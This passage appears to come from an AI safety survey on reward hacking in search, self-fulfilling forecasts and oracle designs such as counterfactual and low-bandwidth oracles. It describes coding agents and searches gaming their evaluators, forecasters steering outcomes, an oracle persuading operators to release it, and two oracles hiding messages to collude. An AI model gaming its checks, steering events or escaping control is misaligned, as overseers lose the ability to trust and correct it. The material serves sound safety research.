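A search can return a loophole even if its generator rarely produces one. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a loophole, and any loophole outscores every legitimate candidate. A best-of-$n$ program draws $n$ candidates independently and returns the one with the highest score. It returns a loophole if at least one of the $n$ candidates is a loophole, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

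| Candidates drawn ($n$) | Chance of returning a loophole | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 8.2 |

The assumption about scores is often realistic. An honest kernel can only be so fast, while one that does nothing takes almost no time.

KL divergence measures how much best-of-$n$ selection changes the probabilities of outputs compared with a single draw. Each output's probability under best-of-$n$ is divided by its probability in a single draw, and the natural logarithm is taken of the result. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs that best-of-$n$ returns, measured in nats. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and one nat if selection makes every output it returns about 2.7 times as likely as before.

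Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The right-hand side is only an upper bound, though earlier papers often gave it as the exact value. If a generator has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however many candidates the program draws, because choosing the better output every time at most doubles its probability.

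The bound grows slowly. Drawing ten times as many candidates adds only about 2.3 nats once $n$ is large, so best-of-$n$ stays fairly close to what the generator already tends to produce. That is reassuring if the generator almost never produces loopholes. If only one candidate in a billion is a loophole, the best of 1,000 will be a loophole about once in a million searches. But a limit on the total movement doesn't limit where the output moves to. In the table's example, drawing 1,000 candidates makes a loophole about 630 times as likely, even though the divergence is at most 5.9 nats. (Asking a text predictor to continue from a description of success can shift its output in a similar way.)

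Evolutionary search can make this worse because it builds new candidates from earlier winners. Suppose one in 1,000 candidates exploits a loophole and the search scores 100 candidates per round. The chance that at least one such candidate appears within ten rounds is 63%, the same as for 1,000 candidates drawn at once. But the search then uses that candidate as a parent, and many of its altered copies will exploit the same loophole. The share of such candidates may jump from one in 1,000 to half the population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

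Experiments also show more exploitation with more search, but the increase is smaller than a constant, independent risk per step would predict. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, AI coding agents repeatedly revised programs using a public set of tests, and researchers compared the results with hidden tests. The public score rose without any real improvement in 26.4% of cases after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. With the same independent risk at each step, the figure after 100 steps would have been about 95%. Some tasks probably had no loophole the agent could reach, however long it kept trying.

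Selection can also reduce cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI agent and kept the better versions. Its designers separated the grade that decided which versions to keep from the feedback that an agent used while working. Later versions cheated less often on kernel tasks not used in the selection, although the grade had never measured cheating. The researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the change. One possible explanation is that cheating on the visible feedback did not improve an agent's grade, so selection did not favour it.

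### What a better checker can do

People who run these searches now use several defences together. The software in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) rejects any kernel whose code tampers with the timer, and restores numerical settings that a candidate may have changed. It also instructs the language model not to cheat, but does not rely on that instruction. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* adds a second AI agent that reads each successful candidate and prevents suspected cheats from being used to produce new candidates.

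Suppose such a reviewer catches 95% of loopholes at random. The share that gets through falls from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000, and the chance that the best of 1,000 designs is a loophole falls from 63% to about 5%. But a search 20 times as big brings that chance back to 63%. The misses may also not be random, and selection favours any trick that the reviewer always overlooks, as with the hospital manager's rejections.

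A checker without mistakes is a much stronger defence. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for ways to arrange as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions without overlaps, and raised the best known number from 592 to 593. Computer arithmetic is slightly inexact, so the evaluator could not confirm that the overlap was exactly zero. But if the total overlap was below about $10^{-20}$, the researchers could prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. A list of positions that passes this test guarantees that a solution exists, no matter how strange the program that found it. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes the general point that once the checker is correct, the code that proposes solutions can work in any way.

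Proof checkers extend this to general theorems. Lean, a software proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a pattern in a three-dimensional geometry problem, a second AI system to write a proof, and a third to translate the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proofs were too hard for the third system to translate, so people had to check them by hand. Lean also can't check whether the theorem entered is the one the user meant to prove. This leaves much less room for loopholes than a timer or a physics simulator does, but few engineering problems have a checker of this kind.

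Even with a bad evaluator, a search like this is less worrying in one respect than an agent that has goals in the world, because the search doesn't involve persuading anyone to install a fake kernel. If people find the fault, they can fix the evaluator and run the search again. Until somebody uses the design, the usual harm is wasted computing time and a false claim of success.

### When somebody builds the design

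That changes if people build what the search returns. In 1997 the software researcher Robert Feldt ran an evolutionary search for a system to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes an account of it. The search almost immediately returned nearly perfect solutions. They applied forces too large for the computer to store correctly, so the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. The full force would have acted on a real aircraft. Feldt was suspicious because the problem should have been hard, and he traced the result to the simulator.

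A kernel that returns the evaluator's leftover answer also fails in real use, because no trusted code has just put the right answer in memory. Users would probably notice that quickly. They might take longer to notice a kernel that works for the tested input sizes but fails on others, a weakness that Lange and colleagues list as common in kernels written by language models.

Testing candidates on real equipment avoids the simulator's errors, but it lets the search exploit the equipment's surroundings instead. One of Bird and Layzell's circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%.

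Testing the design elsewhere, with different parts and inputs, catches many of these failures, but it won't catch a design that works as promised and does harm that nobody measured. Suppose a search for a stronger glue scores only strength, and the strongest candidate gives off toxic fumes. Every laboratory that tests its strength will confirm the result. The effect of the fumes on people played no part in the search. If the manufacturer then scores the next round of glues by sales, the search will also begin to select for effects on buyers.

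## Forecasters whose forecasts change what happens

A forecaster returns a probability instead of a plan or a design, and its score depends on what happens later. If the forecast can't affect the event, the forecaster can score well only by predicting accurately. Predicting rain, for example, doesn't cause it. But many other forecasts can change the outcome because people act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when drivers jam the road that an app predicted would be fastest.

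A prediction is performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. A forecaster whose predictions are performative can also improve its score by making the event easier to predict. This is a loophole, because people ask for forecasts to learn about the world, not to make it more predictable.

### A startup with three correct forecasts

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money the startup receives and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 0.1 or 0.9, the probability of success becomes the number announced. The same is true of 0.8, but that outcome is unstable.

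Let $f(p)$ be the probability of success after the oracle announces $p$. The forecast is still correct after the announcement if

$$f(p) = p$$

A forecast that meets this condition is a fixed point. The founder's question has three, so telling the oracle to be accurate doesn't determine which one it should report.

Heitzig also gives a formula for $f$, which shows why 0.8 is unstable. The slope of $f$ there is about 1.17, so a small change in the forecast causes a slightly larger change in the true probability. If the oracle announces 0.79, the true probability is about 0.788, and announcing 0.788 would lower it further. At 0.1 and 0.9 the slopes are about 0.49 and 0.79, so small errors shrink when someone corrects the forecast this way.

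### How accuracy can reward steering

Suppose the oracle's loss is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it announces $p$ and the true probability is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. The term $q(1-q)$ remains even when the forecast probability is exactly right, because the startup's success is still uncertain. It is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and zero when either is certain. A forecaster with no influence on the outcome can reduce only the first term, but one with influence can also reduce the second by making the outcome more certain.

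At a fixed point, $p = q$, so the expected loss is $p(1-p)$. Suppose the investors are nervous enough that a forecast of 0.02 would also make the actual probability 0.02.

| Forecast that makes itself true | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |

A forecaster that picks the fixed point with the lowest expected loss will announce 0.02, and the startup will almost certainly fail. The forecaster picks 0.02 because it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, not because it prefers failure. If 0.98 were also a fixed point, it would score equally well.

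If the forecaster may report any number, it can score even better with an inaccurate forecast. In Heitzig's original formula, which has no fixed point at 0.02, announcing 0 leaves the startup with a 5% chance of success, and announcing 1 gives it a 95% chance. The expected loss is 0.05 either way, which is lower than at any of the three fixed points. So the best-scoring forecasts both steer the outcome and misstate its probability. Banning 0 and 1 would not help much, because a system that only outputs a number can still use the nearest unblocked strategy, such as a forecast of 0.99, which has an expected loss of 0.051.

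### Reaching a fixed point without looking for one

A forecaster won't necessarily exploit its influence just because doing so would improve its score. Much depends on how developers train it, and Perdomo and colleagues draw the distinction that matters here. Write $L(p, q)$ for the expected loss of forecast $p$ when the true probability is $q$. For a single forecast, their two definitions become

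$$p_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{p} L(p, f(p_{\text{stable}})) \qquad p_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{p} L(p, f(p))$$

A forecast is stable if, in the world that results from announcing it, no other forecast would have a lower loss. An optimal forecast has the lowest loss when each forecast is scored in the world that would result from announcing that forecast. Under squared error, the stable forecasts are the fixed points, including the precarious one at 0.8.

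Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.7 if the forecast is 0.5, and rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points added to the forecast. The only stable forecast is 0.75. The optimal forecast is 0.83, although the true probability is then only 0.77. Overstating the chance of heads makes heads more likely, and the resulting gain in predictability outweighs the error in the forecast.

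Developers often deal with changing data by retraining. They release a model, collect the outcomes, fit a new model to them and repeat. For a single probability under squared error, this means replacing each forecast $p$ with $f(p)$. Heitzig puts the startup's chance of success at 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. Retraining from a forecast of 0.4 gives 0.31, then 0.23, then 0.17, and the forecast eventually settles at 0.1. If the first forecast is 0.85, retraining slowly raises it to 0.9.

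This process never compares the world where the startup fails with the world where it succeeds. It ends at 0.1 or 0.9 depending on where it began, and it would do the same if one of those worlds were much easier to predict. In that sense it does not steer, but the startup's chance of success has still fallen from 40% to 10%.

Retraining may also fail to settle. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts public health action and then looks wrong because the action worked. In an extreme case, officials always prevent an outbreak if the forecast is at least 50%, and otherwise the outbreak always happens. No forecast is then correct, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the model's influence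 is weak enough. For one probability and squared error, the influence is weak enough if any change in the forecast changes the true probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak, so a forecaster that few people listen to has little to gain from steering.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can settle even when predictions strongly influence outcomes. The example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions. If the average watch time equals a video's quality score plus twice the prediction, ordinary retraining produces ever larger predictions. But if the developers add a strong enough penalty for large predictions, the predictions converge to a fixed multiple of the quality score,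 which is the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence.

This is good for ranking videos but not necessarily for forecasting. With a penalty of weight 3, the predictions settle at half the quality score, while people watch for twice the quality score. The model ranks the videos correctly but underestimates every watch time by a factor of four. Hardt's main results also assume that the outcome changes linearly with the prediction, which normally leaves only one fixed point, so they don't cover a choice between fixed points like the one in the startup example.

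### Which training methods reward influence

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work out which common training methods lead to fixed points and which lead to optimal forecasts. The difference can come down to one term in a derivative. When a model adjusts its forecast after seeing an outcome, it normally treats the outcome as given. Under squared error, the average slope it follows is

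$$2(p - f(p))$$

which is zero exactly at the fixed points. If the method also accounts for how the forecast changes the outcome, the slope is

$$2(p - f(p)) + f'(p)(1 - 2p)$$

The extra term is the incentive to steer. In the startup example, it is about 0.39 at a forecast of 0.1, so lowering the forecast further would reduce the loss. At a forecast of 0.9 it is about −0.63, so raising the forecast would reduce the loss. If the forecast has no influence, $f'(p)$ is zero and so is the term.

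| Training method | What it does | Where it tends to end |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on observed outcomes | Moves each forecast towards what happened | A fixed point, if it settles |
| Policy gradients | Makes forecasts that scored well more likely | An optimal forecast |
| Q-learning | Estimates the average score of each forecast and picks the highest | An optimal forecast |
| Outer search over learners | Keeps the learners with the best total score | Learners that exploit their influence |

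Policy gradients and Q-learning are forms of reinforcement learning that don't need a model of how investors think. If announcing 0.02 usually earns a good score, they make that forecast more common, whatever the reason for the score.

A model trained only on old records can't affect those records, so its training doesn't reward using forecasts to steer events. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if such a model tries to match its forecast to its beliefs about the world, and those beliefs correctly include the forecast's effects, it could settle only on a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probabilities that result from making it. They analyse which behaviour a training method rewards, and they caution that the trained network may still pursue a different objective on new questions.

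### Experiments with an outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners would exploit their influence when their designers didn't want them to. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data caused by a learner's own outputs. They call an incentive "hidden" if exploiting it would improve the learner's score but the learner behaves as if it weren't there.

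In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero in the next round. A bad prediction for B therefore makes A easier to predict later.

Another test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns the learner half a point more in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. Training rewards only the current round, so the learner should always defect. Cooperating counts as failure because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its later situation.

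Learners trained the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners side by side, regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners then often failed, especially when there were many of them and replacements were frequent. The scoring rule was the same as before, but a learner that happened to cooperate put itself in a better position, scored well and got copied.

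Looking further ahead can't be the whole explanation, because learners also failed when the outer loop compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation and high scores go together. Q-learning failed in three of five runs without an outer loop, apparently for the same reason. In those runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time, although its designers had set it to count only the immediate reward.

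The researchers tried to fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner got the benefit of any investment. This reduced failures in both tests to near the level seen with ordinary training, with some exceptions. When ten learners swapped places and the outer loop compared them every round, cooperation still reached up to 20%.

The fix did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where a small network predicted which type of article each user would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among learners that were more than 60% accurate, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than ordinary learners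 with the same accuracy. Less accurate ones caused less change than ordinary learners.

Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into their simulation, so the simulation can't show how often real news sites have this problem. More generally, a training method with no incentive to steer can acquire one when someone adds a selection step around it. A company that tries several forecasters on the public and keeps the one with the best record has added such a step, even if it considers this ordinary quality control.

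### What scoring rules can and can't fix

Choosing a better score may not remove the incentive. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that honest reporting is best, provided the forecast doesn't affect the event. Squared error is a proper scoring rule once we turn the loss into a reward by flipping its sign. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules relies on that condition, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

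When a forecast can influence the outcome, an honest forecast may no longer earn the best score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that the usual scoring rules can reward manipulation of a yes-or-no outcome, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this within a particular model of influence. Oesterheld and colleagues allow much more general kinds of influence. They assume that the forecaster knows how people will react to each forecast, but that the designers of the score don't.

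They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes), there are situations with a single fixed point where another forecast scores better. This can happen even if the world dampens the forecast's influence, as with the coin. They also show that such situations are not rare. If the reaction to forecasts varies smoothly and is drawn from a sufficiently spread-out random distribution, then with probability one, the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point that leaves every outcome possible.

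The errors can be small if the forecast has little influence. Suppose a change in the forecast changes the true probabilities by at most $K$ times as much. For squared error and two outcomes, their bound implies that the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most $K/2$. If $K$ is 0.2, the forecast can be off by up to 10 percentage points, and in the coin example it was off by nearly 7.

When there are only two possible outcomes, designers can do better with a different scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any limit $K$ and any tolerance above zero, some proper scoring rule keeps every best-scoring forecast within that tolerance of the truth. If $K$ is below 1, another such rule also keeps the forecast within that tolerance of the single fixed point.

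However, these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and the disparity grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that every rule offering this guarantee has the same drawback. An AI trained on one might learn to forecast well only where the rewards for accuracy are large.

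Requiring accuracy also leaves the forecaster with a choice in the startup example. Under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point between two others never has the best score of the three, so the forecaster would choose 0.1 or 0.9 over 0.8. The rules in the two-outcome proof give higher scores to fixed points where the first-listed outcome is more likely, so the forecaster has a reason to prefer 0.9 if the designers list success first and 0.1 if they list failure first. Either forecast would be honest, but the founder's chance of success would depend on the order in which the designers listed the outcomes.

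With three outcomes, even accuracy can't be guaranteed. For any limit $K$ above zero on the forecast's influence, there is some tolerance so small that no proper scoring rule can meet it in every situation within that limit. As $K$ shrinks, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than in proportion to $K$. The proof relies on the third outcome giving the forecaster more directions in which to misreport. It can choose one that lowers its score only a little but pushes the true probabilities in a direction that raises its score more.

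Changing the score is therefore not enough in general. Other proposals ask the oracle about a world in which nobody reads its answer, or have it report a set of probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if a forecaster reports fixed points, people could use it only for questions that have exactly one fixed point, which is desirable. To identify those questions, people would have to know how everyone would react to every possible forecast, which in this model only the forecaster knows.

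## Oracles redesigned to gain nothing from steering

A forecaster can gain from steering only if its forecast changes the event and the event changes its score. Permanently removing either link would make the forecaster less useful, because people want forecasts they can act on and a forecaster needs to learn from outcomes. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a design that keeps both links but never lets them operate on the same occasion.

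Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately start from pessimistic assumptions, reasoning that a design that is safe under them will also be safe for weaker systems. They suppose that an oracle chooses one output from a long list, and that at least one output, $e$, would lead people to release the oracle, perhaps through a bribe, a threat or a clever argument. Escape earns the highest possible reward, so an intelligent oracle that maximises reward will choose $e$ even if the box around it is perfect.

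### Rewards for answers that nobody reads

If the operators switch the oracle off after it answers but before anyone reads the answer, it has no incentive to manipulate them, but also none to answer correctly. The counterfactual oracle solves this with occasional erasures, events in which nobody sees the answer and a machine grades it.

Suppose the question is about a number $F$, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle gives an answer $o$ without knowing whether an erasure will happen. Usually none does, so the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. In a small share of cases, perhaps one in 100, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the company to report its profit, compares that with the answer and pays the reward. In symbols,

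$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule such as $-(F-o)^2$.

The oracle can earn something only in an erasure, so it does best by giving the answer that would score highest if one happened. In that case nobody reads $o$, so $o$ can't affect $F$, and a proper scoring rule rewards honesty again. The best report is

$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$$

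which is the expected profit given that an erasure $E$ happens and nobody reads the forecast. The oracle no longer has a reason to choose $e$. If people read it, the reward stays at zero, and if they don't, it persuades nobody.

This argument holds only if the answer can't corrupt its grader. That is easy to arrange when the answer is a single number but harder when it is a long text or a program, as shown by the design searches that tampered with their own evaluators.

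### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the profits run from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If investors and customers do see it, the profit becomes

$$0.7 \times \text{baseline} + 0.6 \times \text{forecast}$$

where the baseline is the profit without a forecast. The network learned only from erasures, and its error on unread forecasts fell to zero.

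Its error on published forecasts did not. For a company with a baseline of 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6, and publishing that raises the profit to 7.8. In general the forecast is too low by 0.3 times the baseline, which is 7.5 for the largest company. For the company with a baseline of 6, a forecast of 10.5 would come true, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. A reader who knew the formula could correct 6 to 7.8, but if all the investors did this, they would react to 7.8 instead of 6, and the profit would be 8.88.

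So the experiment measures the drawbacks of the design. It doesn't test whether the design restrains an oracle that has something to gain from steering, because the network had no way to escape and each company had only one self-fulfilling forecast.

The oracle also learns slowly. With one erasure in every 100 questions, it needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 graded answers, and users go without an answer 1,000 times.

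### The same design as a diagram

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw such systems as diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, and another from the state of the world to the reward. The first represents the oracle's ability to influence the world, and the second represents its incentive to do so. When people read a counterfactual oracle's answer, the reward is zero whatever happens, so no arrow leads into the reward. When an erasure happens, the arrow from the answer to the world disappears. The oracle therefore never has the ability and the incentive at the same time.

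A diagram like this can mislead if it leaves out an arrow. If a clerk peeks at the hidden answers and mentions them to a friend who trades shares, the answers can again affect the market, even though the diagram shows no arrow between them.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams the same idea using two copies of the world. The oracle's answer affects the actual world, but its reward depends on the other copy, where nobody reads the answer.

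*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an oracle with a learned world model in which people always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would be most accurate in that modeled world, then displays it in the real one. Because the screen is blank only in the model, users still see every answer.

The oracle has to learn how people behave after seeing a blank screen, but real people never see one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design avoids this problem by actually erasing some answers. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people asked about something else, since investors learn no more about a share price from a rainfall forecast than from a blank screen. This would probably work for routine questions, but it is less convincing for a question so important that people would behave differently if they got no answer.

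### Which questions it can answer

The counterfactual oracle needs questions that a machine can grade after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure happens.

The same method can apply to difficult intellectual work. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for this design had the oracle say what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. Suppose a team wants a report that would take it a year to write. If an erasure happens, the team writes the report, and the grader measures how closely the oracle's version matches it. Otherwise the team reads the oracle's version and saves a year. The team must be willing to spend that year whenever an erasure happens.

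The design is especially well suited to warnings. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. For example, health officials who ask how many people an epidemic will kill want to know what happens if they do nothing, which is close to what happens if nobody reads the forecast.

### Second questions and second oracles

After an erasure, the users still want the answer, and Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect them to ask again, perhaps in different words. If the users read the second answer and act on it, the grader scores the first answer in a world that an oracle has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle would report $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1)$, the expectation if nobody reads its answer, but the users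 want $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2)$, the expectation if nobody reads either answer.

Nobody can enforce this rule on a competitor. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where nobody reads its forecast but everybody reads the other oracle's.

Suppose investors in the company formula react to whichever forecast they can see. If one oracle forecasts 6, the other should forecast $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. The best reply to 7.8 is 8.88, and the best reply to that is about 9.5. The two forecasts are best replies to each other only when both are 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was supposed to rule out. If there are several self-fulfilling forecasts, as in the startup example, the pair could settle on any of them. This can happen without either oracle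 intending it, because each is honestly predicting a world that contains the other.

A shared erasure would prevent the drift. If one random draw hides both forecasts, neither oracle is rewarded in a world where people read the other's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke already let one erasure cover many questions by adding up the scores. A single laboratory could easily arrange a shared erasure, but rival companies would have to agree to it. Rubi and Johannes also consider having the oracle predict a world in which nobody can build oracles, but they don't know how to train it to do so, and such a world might differ too much from ours for the answers to be useful.

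Oracles might also collude deliberately. Suppose two counterfactual oracles have their answers erased separately, and each hides in its answer a plan that leads readers to build a machine that will give the other oracle a perfect score. Oracle A gets its perfect score when people read B's answer but not A's, and B gets its own in the opposite case. Hiding the plan doesn't reduce either oracle's reward, because an oracle earns nothing when people read its own answer. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to hide a plan, since the plan helps only the other oracle. But an oracle that expects a similar system to choose as it does might find hiding the plan worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams leave out agents that reason this way.

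The design also assumes that the oracle values only the reward for the current question. If it values later rewards too, it has a reason to manipulate a published answer even though that answer brings no reward itself, because the answer might persuade people to ask easier questions next time. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce oracles that treat each question separately, but they say nobody can guarantee this or knows how to make it more likely.

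### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people believe are safe. In the extreme case it can say only yes or no, and it is hard to see how it could persuade anyone to release it with either answer. Designers could allow more general answers by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter messages.

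People always read this oracle's answer, so it may still gain from steering. Suppose it has to pick from a list the share that will rise most next week, with a reward of 1 for the best performer, 0 for the worst and values in between for the rest. Naming a share may lead people to buy it, so the oracle does best by naming one that its answer will push to the top. Restricting the oracle to a list keeps it from escaping but doesn't stop it from choosing a self-fulfilling answer.

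Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. For example, people could ask an oracle which of ten bridges has a hidden crack, because its answer doesn't affect which bridge is cracked.

The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers, but it can handle questions that need human judgement. Suppose a foundation asks which of 20 research projects is most likely to succeed. It could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, have judges rate the results, and base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice scored. This rewards the oracle for picking projects that will impress the judges, which may not be the ones that do the most good.

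Short answers that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Suppose people have checked all 32 possible 5-bit messages and trust each one, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. They have checked the 32 messages each oracle can send, but not the $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Similarly, two household chemicals that are safe separately can give off poisonous gas when mixed.

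This is harmless if people can grade the first half of the answer and shut down the first oracle before they consult the second. If they can grade only the complete answer, both oracles are still due a reward when people read it. Each can then supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message gets them released. A single oracle that adds up its rewards over several questions can do the same alone, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require its reward to depend only on the next output.

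### Reporting a set so that nothing is left to choose

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. It assumes that nobody reads the forecast, but the founder in the startup example does read it. A counterfactual oracle would forecast a 0.4 chance of success, and once her investors had read that, her chance would be about 0.31.

But an oracle that picks one of the self-fulfilling forecasts, 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, is choosing her future. Heitzig wants to remove that choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance. He doesn't mind that the answer influences events, since people consult oracles in order to be influenced.

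Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set $C$. It isn't enough to require that $f(C)$ lies in $C$. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass that test and neither contains a smaller set that does, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 passes too, but tells the founder nothing. Heitzig's condition is stricter:

$$C = \{ f(C') : C' \subseteq C \}$$

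A founder who hears that her chance is one of several numbers may act as if the oracle had announced only some of them. The condition requires that her resulting chance is still in the original set, however she narrows it down. It also excludes any number that no such narrowing would produce. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, and the oracle has to report it.

The oracle can build the set step by step. It starts with 0.4, the probability if it gives no answer. It then adds 0.31, the probability after announcing 0.4, followed by the probabilities that would result from announcing 0.31 alone or both numbers together, and so on. In the startup example, the resulting set contains every probability from 0.1 to about 0.26 and separate points above that.

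Such an answer is awkward to use, so the designers can require an unbroken range. The answer is then 0.1 to 0.4. It runs from the probability without an answer to the self-fulfilling forecast that the founder would reach by asking again and again. Heitzig proves that this pattern holds under two conditions. A higher single forecast must never lower the true probability or make it jump, and a range must never provoke a reaction outside those that its individual values would provoke. (The startup example breaks the second condition but still gives this range.)

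This range leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, so the founder doesn't learn that her investors' confidence could make success likely. Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, so its range is 0.1 to 0.9. The effect of each answer follows from his formula for the founder's reaction.

| The oracle announces | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
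| 0.1 to 0.4 | About 22% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | About 41% |

The narrower range still cuts her chance of success nearly in half, even though the oracle didn't pick it for being easy to predict. The wider range does her little harm, mainly because it gives her almost no information.

The rule can handle averages and other statistics as well as probabilities, and it gives a single number if the forecast has no influence. But the oracle has to predict how people would react to every set it might announce, and only its prediction for the set it announces can be checked against what happens. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. The designers also have to make some choices, such as whether to use the narrow or the wide version, but they do so before anyone asks a question.

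Heitzig suggests that a neural network estimate the reactions and a separate fixed program search for the set. The developers would grade the network only on accuracy. A network that valued its later scores could still skew its estimates, and the program would turn them into a biased set. Heitzig's rule also covers only one oracle at a time. With two such oracles, the reaction to one report depends on what the other announces, so neither can compute its answer without the other's.

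### Forecasters that compete

Another way to deal with influence is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each option and then choose one. If a forecast affects events only through that choice, a forecast that assumes a given choice can't change its own outcome. But the forecaster can still gain by influencing which option people choose.

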